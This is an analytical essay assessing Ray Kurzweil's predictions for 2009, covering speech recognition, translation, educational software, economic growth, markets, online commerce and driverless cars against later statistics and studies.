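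None of his evidence shows how well the apps translated. He mentions that Jibbigo became the top iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there and that the website Gizmodo included it among its best apps, but curiosity could explain a good launch week. Casual speech would probably translate poorly, because the software has to recognise the words before it can translate and speak them, and a mistake in recognition spoils the later steps. If a recogniser gets 80% of words right and the errors are independent, a ten-word sentence has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of being recognised without a mistake. This is a rough guide, since real errors tend to cluster and clear speech on a familiar subject does better.

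Molly, a fictional character who talks with Kurzweil in the book, complains in this chapter that the translating phones are "constantly screwing up". That was probably a good description of the technology. Because the forecast allowed for such errors, bad translations alone would not make it wrong, but this caveat doesn't apply to the claim that people commonly used the phones.

Kurzweil was clearly right that people would widely use software to translate written works. By 2010, Google Translate was free and covered 57 languages. Google had built it from large collections of existing translations, and it did not need to recognise speech.

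### Devices for deaf people

Kurzweil expected deaf people to carry machines that displayed what others were saying, either as text or through an animated figure using sign language. He wrote that these machines would have "eliminated the primary communication handicap associated with deafness".

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 deaf people would commonly use machines that turned speech into text or animated signing, and that these would eliminate the communication handicap of deafness. He grades the prediction "partially correct" because dictation software "could also be used" in this way, but explains that Nuance had not targeted the market and that nobody had connected the animated signing to speech recognition. No part of the prediction seems to have been correct, since deaf people did not commonly use the machines, could not choose signing and still faced the handicap.

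Besides Nuance's lack of interest, accuracy was probably also an obstacle. Kurzweil measured his 99.5% accuracy on his own voice, after training the software. A deaf person needs to follow friends, strangers and shop assistants, who have not trained the software and may be standing across a noisy room. The error rates for conversation are more relevant to that use.

### Why faster hardware was not enough

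By Kurzweil's estimate, computerised products became about a thousand times more capable for the same price between 1999 and 2009. Speech recognition improved far less. According to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015), the error rate on Switchboard was 43% in 1995, and a Cambridge University system reached 19.3% in 2000. The traditional recogniser with a 23.6% error rate came about a decade later. This comparison understates the progress, because the later system was an ordinary baseline and Cambridge's was carefully engineered for a formal evaluation. Still, if computing had been the main obstacle, a thousandfold gain should have made a more visible difference.

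A faster processor lets a recogniser consider more possible sentences in the same time. But if the recogniser's statistics give the wrong sentence a higher probability than the right one, a more thorough search will still end with the wrong sentence.

In 2010 the writer Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead. Coding Horror repeats his argument that accuracy had stalled at 80% in 2001 and that more data or computing power made no difference. A commenter on Econlib (2010) pointed out that Fortner's curve ended in 2002, so it could not show a decade without progress. Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* objected that a technology is not dead because it falls short of a film computer. Fortner turned out to be wrong about the technology's future, but he was right that conversation remained a serious problem.

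The large improvement came from replacing the bell-curve mixtures with deep neural networks, which pass the sound measurements through many layers of simple units and learn from examples which patterns matter. *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* reports that this change cut the error rate from 23.6% to 17.0% with the same 309 hours of training speech. IBM reached 8.0% in 2015.

In 2016 Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft reached a word error rate of 5.8%, just below the 5.9% they had measured for professionals. On calls between friends and relatives, the figures were 11.0% and 11.3%. IBM disputed the claim that machines had caught up. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reports 5.1% for the best human transcriber and 5.5% for IBM's machine, with a wider gap on calls between friends and relatives. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the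 Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) puts an IBM research system at 2.3%, better than people, but the paper corrected the reference transcripts, so its figure is not directly comparable. On this test, machines matched people seven or eight years after 2009 and moved clearly ahead only later.

Kurzweil could reply that these networks needed the growth in computing he had forecast, and that is largely true. Xiong and colleagues say the basic network structures had long been known but had only recently come to dominate. They did part of their training on graphics processors, the same type of chip that gave a $1,000 computer its trillion operations per second in 2009. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* also gives much of the credit to cheap computing and to the huge collections of speech and text that online services gathered.

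This supports his general expectation but not his date. The graphics cards were on sale in 2009 and the network designs were older, yet the leading systems used the earlier method. Researchers still had to learn how to train large networks for this task and collect enough speech, and chip prices give little indication of how long that will take. In a 2020 comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a reader wrote that good transcription and the use of translation apps in ordinary conversation had arrived only in the previous few years. The commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 by extending the trends of the older methods, and gave Kurzweil credit for his software forecasts, which is fair if he is allowed an extra decade.

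Reddy had made a similar error in 1976, when he predicted a $20,000 system for connected speech within ten years. Such systems took longer to arrive, although the eventual products cost far less.

### Speech and translation in 2025 and 2026

The assistants Kurzweil described now exist, though most have no animated face. ChatGPT and similar programs can hold open-ended spoken conversations, which goes well beyond the narrow interfaces he expected for 2009. Recent phones from Apple, Google and Samsung can translate a call while the speakers talk, and ordinary phones can show live captions for deaf users.

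Accuracy still depends heavily on the setting. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (2026), a review of studies in medicine, cites word error rates of 7.4% for general dictation, about 25% in mental health care and 71% for emergency department notes. Some of the studies tested older software, so these figures don't show what the best current systems can do.

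Newer medical products transcribe the whole visit and write the notes, so the doctor doesn't have to dictate them. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (2025) tested such products on simulated visits. The transcripts from four products averaged 13.9 errors per visit, and about a fifth of those errors reached the notes.

Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that most text might plausibly come from speech within ten years, but typing still appears to be the normal way to write. Accuracy is only part of the reason. In controlled experiments cited in the 2026 review, speech recognition slowed documentation by 16% to 18% compared with typing. Many people also write in shared offices or on trains, where they would rather not speak aloud, and they often work out what they want to say by editing it on the screen.

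## Education and the economy

Kurzweil marked only three of his 147 predictions plainly wrong, and all three concern education or business. He had expected students to dictate most of their text, cars to steer themselves along intelligent roads, and an American company to be worth more than a trillion dollars. He graded 17 of his 21 education predictions and 14 of his 19 business predictions correct or essentially correct, but official statistics contradict several of those grades.

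### The forecast classroom

Kurzweil expected students of all ages to have their own computer, a thin tablet weighing under a pound with a display sharp enough for reading. They would use it mainly by voice and with a pencil-like pointer. Teachers instructing groups of children would still be common, but schools would rely more and more on software, leaving teachers to "attend primarily to issues of motivation, psychological well-being, and socialization".

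Kurzweil grades the tablet forecast essentially correct, citing a 2006 survey in which 97% of college undergraduates owned a computer and the fact that smartphones weigh less than a pound. But the forecast covered "students of all ages", and few people would describe a phone of that time as a tablet. The first iPad went on sale in 2010 and weighed 1.5 pounds. He gives partial credit to the forecast about voice and pointers, counting a finger on a touch screen as the pencil-like pointer it described.

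Schools bought many computers. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Digest of Education Statistics* (2009) reports that in 2005 the average public school had 154 instructional computers and 94% of teaching rooms had internet access, up from 51% in 1998. Students still had to share, with one instructional computer for every five public school students in fall 2000, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. By fall 2008, there was one with internet access for every 3.1 students. Only 4% of schools gave students handheld devices, and 6% had computers that students could take home.

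Gray, Thomas and Lewis (2010), in *Teachers' Use of Educational Technology in U.S. Public Schools*, report a national survey of teachers from the first half of 2009. Almost every teacher had a computer in the classroom, but there were 5.3 students per computer kept there. Including laptops on carts and other computers that teachers could bring in, there were 1.7 students per computer. That ratio is probably too low, because several teachers could count the same cart.

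Forty percent of the teachers said they or their students often used computers in class, 29% said sometimes, and 29% said rarely or never. A teacher showing slides would count as use. Kurzweil's forecast that computers would "play a central role in all facets of education", which he grades correct, was too strong. He was right that schools would recognise the importance of computers but would not be at the cutting edge.

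Kurzweil also says he correctly predicted that people would do most of their reading on displays. He may be right, given how much email and web text people read by 2009, but his main statistic does not show it. He cites surveys in which children aged 8 to 18 spent more than twice as long on computers, excluding games, as reading print. That computer time includes watching videos.

### Did software teach as well as teachers?

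Kurzweil predicted that "recent controversial studies" would show that students learned basic skills such as reading and mathematics as readily from software as from human teachers, at least when a teacher had more than one student, and that most students and parents would have accepted this for years. He grades the whole prediction correct, citing studies in which reading software helped poor students, students with attention disorders and others at risk of falling behind. Evidence that software helped these students does not show that it taught them as well as a teacher would.

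Congress asked whether teaching software raised achievement, and by 2009 the US Department of Education had run a trial to find out. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007) describes the first year. The department chose 16 products from 160 submissions, favouring those with some earlier evidence of effectiveness. The trial covered 132 schools, 439 teachers and 9,424 students, mostly in poorer districts.

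Within each school, the researchers randomly assigned volunteer teachers to use one of the products or to teach as usual. Without random assignment, enthusiastic teachers might have chosen the software and gotten better results for other reasons. Teachers in the comparison group could still use any other software they had. Students took tests in autumn 2004 and again the following spring.

The follow-up report, *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues, 2009), gives the average scores from that first year. Except for algebra, the scores are on a scale from 1 to 99, with a national average of 50.

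| Subject | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, first grade | 50.2 | 49.5 |
| Reading, fourth grade | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Mathematics, sixth grade | 52.2 | 50.8 |
| Algebra (% of answers correct) | 37.3 | 38.1 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers then followed a smaller group of 10 products, 77 schools, 176 teachers and 3,280 students for a second year to see whether experience with the software helped. The effect of the algebra products improved, the effect of the sixth-grade mathematics products got worse, and the effects of the reading products did not change significantly.

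Campuzano and colleagues also combined the two years to test each of the ten products separately. Only LeapTrack, a reading program for fourth-graders, significantly raised scores. Viadero (2009) reported that the study had cost $14.4 million and described the gain as enough to move a typical student from the 50th to the 54th percentile. Even that result could be luck, because if none of the ten products worked, there would be about a 22% chance of at least one showing a significant gain (1 − 0.975^10).

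These results give Kurzweil only weak support. Test scores did not fall when software took up roughly a tenth of lesson time, which is what one would expect if students learned as readily from software as from teachers. But the trial compared teachers who had the software with teachers who did not, rather than comparing software with teachers. The software was also used too little for a modest difference to show. If students learned a fifth less during that tenth of their lessons, they would lose only 2% of a year's learning, which the trial probably could not have detected.

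The classroom observations support Kurzweil slightly more. When students used the products, they were more likely to work on their own, and teachers were less likely to lecture and more likely to help individuals. However, teachers helped by pointing out key ideas and giving hints, which is still teaching. Gray and colleagues found that software for basic skills was fairly common, especially in poor areas. In the schools with the most poverty, 83% of teachers said their students sometimes or often used technology to learn or practise them, compared with 61% in the schools with the least.

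Kurzweil grades his forecast about the teacher's role essentially correct, though he concedes that schools would not rely on software for a few more years. Part of his evidence is a British review that recommended putting computing skills at the core of the primary curriculum, which is mostly a plan to teach children about computers. Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum, asked whether anybody would recognise Kurzweil's description as a school of the time. These surveys and trials suggest that few teachers would have recognised it.

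### Kurzweil's reading software and distance learning

Kurzweil supports several education claims with his own products. He founded Kurzweil Educational Systems in 1996, two years before he wrote the chapter, and sold it in 2005. Its main product, Kurzweil 3000, reads a page aloud while highlighting the words on an image of the page. The chapter predicts reading systems that do this, so he was partly forecasting his own business's future. He also cites Blio, an e-reader program from a later company of his, which was not available to the public in 2009.

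These products are good evidence that the technology existed, but much weaker evidence for Kurzweil's forecast that preschool and elementary school children would "routinely" use such software until their reading caught up with their intellectual level. He grades that forecast correct and calls Kurzweil 3000 the leading product for children with dyslexia, but he does not say how many children used it. He also forecast that studies would show benefits from seeing and hearing text together, and he supports this with research that his own company conducted. In one report he cites on teachers' attitudes, 63% believed the software had improved their students' skills, including nine of the ten teachers whose students used it at least several times a week, but this figure measures teachers' opinions rather than students' learning.

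His forecast of distance learning was much more accurate. He expected lectures and seminars with scattered participants to be commonplace by 2009, and they already were by 2006, even without a generous definition. Almost 3.5 million American students, nearly a fifth of all students in higher education, took at least one online course in fall 2006. That number had grown by 9.7% in a year, while the total number of students grew by 1.5%. Two-thirds of accredited colleges offered distance courses.

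### Continuous expansion

Kurzweil predicted that, "despite occasional corrections", the economy would expand continuously and prosper in the ten years before 2009 because products and services increasingly consisted of knowledge. He grades this prediction correct.

The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private organisation, sets the accepted dates of American recessions, which it defines as significant declines across the economy lasting more than a few months. By its dates, the United States was in recession from March to November 2001 and again from December 2007 to June 2009. The second recession lasted 18 months, compared with an average of 11 for recessions since 1945. The year Kurzweil was describing was hardly prosperous, with unemployment reaching 10% in October 2009, up from 5% at the start of the second recession.

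Kurzweil wrote during the economic expansion that began in March 1991, which NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement November 26, 2001* (2001) describes as the longest on its records. A forecaster in 1998 could easily have mistaken this long boom for a permanent change.

The later outcomes in his own table are mixed. Real output is the value of everything the economy produces, adjusted for inflation.

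| Year | Real output (trillions of 2005 dollars) | Real output per person (2005 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 10.78 | 38,592 |
| 2005 | 12.64 | 42,697 |
| 2007 | 13.25 | 43,926 |
| 2008 | 13.31 | 43,714 |
| 2009 | 12.99 | 42,247 |

Output rose by about 20% in ten years, or just under 2% a year. Knapp, quoted in The New Atlantis, therefore goes too far in the other direction when he calls the period "a decade of economic stagnation". But output per person fell in both 2008 and 2009, and ended below its 2005 level. The annual figures don't show the 2001 recession because output for that year as a whole was slightly higher than in 2000.

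Kurzweil's first defence is that he allowed for "occasional corrections". The brief recession of 2001 could reasonably count as one. But if the worst American downturn since the 1930s also counts, it is hard to think of anything short of a full depression that would have made the forecast wrong. A reader who relied on the forecast in 1999 would not have expected a tenth of the workforce to be unemployed in 2009.

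His second defence is that official output figures mostly leave out improvements in quality. He argues that the memory and processing power of a 2009 iPhone would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in 1999. He has a point about free online services and entirely new products, which statisticians struggle to value. However, American statisticians had been adjusting computer prices for quality since the 1980s, so the real output figures already include part of the improvement. A component's past cost is also a poor measure of its benefit to the buyer, and Kurzweil himself says that people would not have paid thousands of dollars for an iPod.

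Adjusting growth figures for better products, such as phones, would not turn the recession into an expansion. Products were improving in 2006 as well as in 2009, so the adjustment would raise growth in both years and still leave a sharp slowdown between them. It would also do little for people who had lost their jobs.

The forecast attributes prosperity to computing, but rapid progress in computing did not protect the rest of the economy. Knapp argued that better computers may have contributed to the crash by making possible the complicated financial products behind it. That is plausible, though cheap credit and careless lending also mattered.

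Kurzweil also predicted that economists would worry about falling prices in the early 2000s and then quickly realise that they were a good thing. He grades the prediction partially correct because some economists did worry, but admits that most never agreed with him. Overall prices actually rose, by 26.5% between 1999 and 2009 according to the price index in his own table, although the price of a given amount of computing fell sharply.

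### Shares and bonds

The chapter says that "the greatest gains continue to be in the value of the stock market". Kurzweil grades this partially correct, arguing that shares did better than bonds and property, which he says had significant losses.

This is wrong for the United States. From the start of 2000 to the end of 2009, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about 9% even with dividends reinvested, while a broad index of American bonds returned about 85%. If the period starts a year earlier, as it does for one of Kurzweil's share indices, shares gained about 10%, still far less than bonds. House prices in twenty large cities had fallen steeply from their peak by the end of 2009 but were still more than 40% above their January 2000 level.

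The forecast deserves no credit. Kurzweil notes that the Dow Jones index rose from under 10,000 at the start of 1999 to over 10,000 at the end of 2009, but that is a small gain for eleven years, and it depends on starting before the last year of the technology boom. He also cites a 22% return for the world's share markets over the decade, but American prices rose by 26.5%, so an American who earned that return would have lost purchasing power.

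### Half of all transactions

Kurzweil predicted that "at least half of all transactions" would take place online, and he grades this prediction as correct. His main evidence is currency trading, which he describes as fully automated through the internet. He cites a 2007 survey by the Bank for International Settlements, which put trading in the main currency markets at $3.2 trillion a day.

Whether this supports his forecast depends on what one counts. If the measure is the amount of money moved, a few thousand traders moving trillions of dollars outweigh everybody else, and the forecast is probably true. But banks already moved very large sums electronically in 1998, so on that reading he predicted little change. Most readers would have taken the forecast to be about purchases. Online sales were only about 4% of US retail sales in 2009, according to the Census Bureau. Business trade was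 much closer to his number, with electronic orders accounting for about 40% of American manufacturers' shipments. Many of those orders went over private networks that firms had used for years.

The prediction appears in a chapter about everyday life that also describes people strolling through virtual shopping malls. For shopping, it was about twelve times too high. Kurzweil correctly predicted that online shops would offer samples, secure payment and quick downloads, but he greatly overestimated how soon most spending would move online.

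### China and other successes

China emerged as "a powerful economic player", as Kurzweil predicted. Its economy grew by 8.7% in 2009, in the middle of the financial crisis, and was overtaking Japan's as the world's second largest. Kurzweil says that China's rise was not so clear in the 1990s. It was not certain, but by his own figures China's growth had averaged 9% a year since 1978, so he only had to expect a twenty-year trend to continue.

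Kurzweil was also right that the United States would remain the leading economy, that more people would work with colleagues in other places, and that household robots would exist without being fully accepted. By 2010, iRobot had sold more than five million home robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. These forecasts were modest and came true as worded.

### The trillion-dollar company

Kurzweil predicted that a company "west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon Line" would pass a trillion dollars in market value. He meant Microsoft, based near Seattle, and says the prediction was partly a joke. In 2010 Microsoft was worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars.

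The Mason–Dixon line, the boundary between Pennsylvania and Maryland, lies at about 39.7 degrees north. Apple became the first American company worth a trillion dollars in August 2018, but its headquarters in Cupertino, California, are more than two degrees south of that latitude. Amazon, based in Seattle, became the first trillion-dollar American company north of it when it briefly passed the mark on 4 September 2018. Microsoft followed in April 2019, about a decade after Kurzweil's target date of 2009.

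Kurzweil marks his prediction of a trillion-dollar company wrong because he had meant an American company. He could have counted PetroChina, which briefly passed a trillion dollars in November 2007, and he jokes that Beijing is west of the Mississippi and north of the line. He is right to judge the prediction by what he meant, but he does not do this consistently. He would also have had to mark "half of all transactions" wrong if he had judged it by what he and his readers probably had in mind.

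### Intelligent roads and driverless cars

Kurzweil's chapter on 2009 predicted that a car's guidance computer would lock onto control sensors in long-distance highways, letting the driver "sit back and relax". The idea was plausible in 1998, because a year earlier a consortium backed by the US government had demonstrated cars that steered themselves along magnets buried in a highway near San Diego.

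Drivers have little reason to buy the equipment for such a system until many roads have sensors, and governments have little reason to install sensors until many cars can use them. A car with its own sensors avoids this problem because it can use ordinary roads, but it is much harder to build because it has to recognise lanes, vehicles and pedestrians for itself.

By 2009 engineers had made good progress on the harder approach. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held races for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in 2004 and 2005. Its 2007 contest took place in an urban setting, where cars had to obey traffic laws, avoid other vehicles and take their turn at four-way stops. By October 2010 Google's test cars had covered more than 140,000 miles in California, with people on board ready to take over. Nobody could buy a driverless car or ride in one as an ordinary passenger.

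Kurzweil marks the forecast "wrong (about ten years off)". That was a good estimate for driverless cars. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020. In 2026 its cars carry paying passengers in several American cities, although most cars on the road still need a driver.

Ten years was far too optimistic for intelligent roads. Passengers can now sit back and relax in Waymo's cars, which navigate with cameras, radar, laser scanners and detailed maps. The cars do not depend on control sensors in the road, so a company that had spent the 2000s making such sensors for highways would have had no customers. Kurzweil also expected highways to come first, but Waymo started with local streets and offered highway trips to the public only in November 2025.
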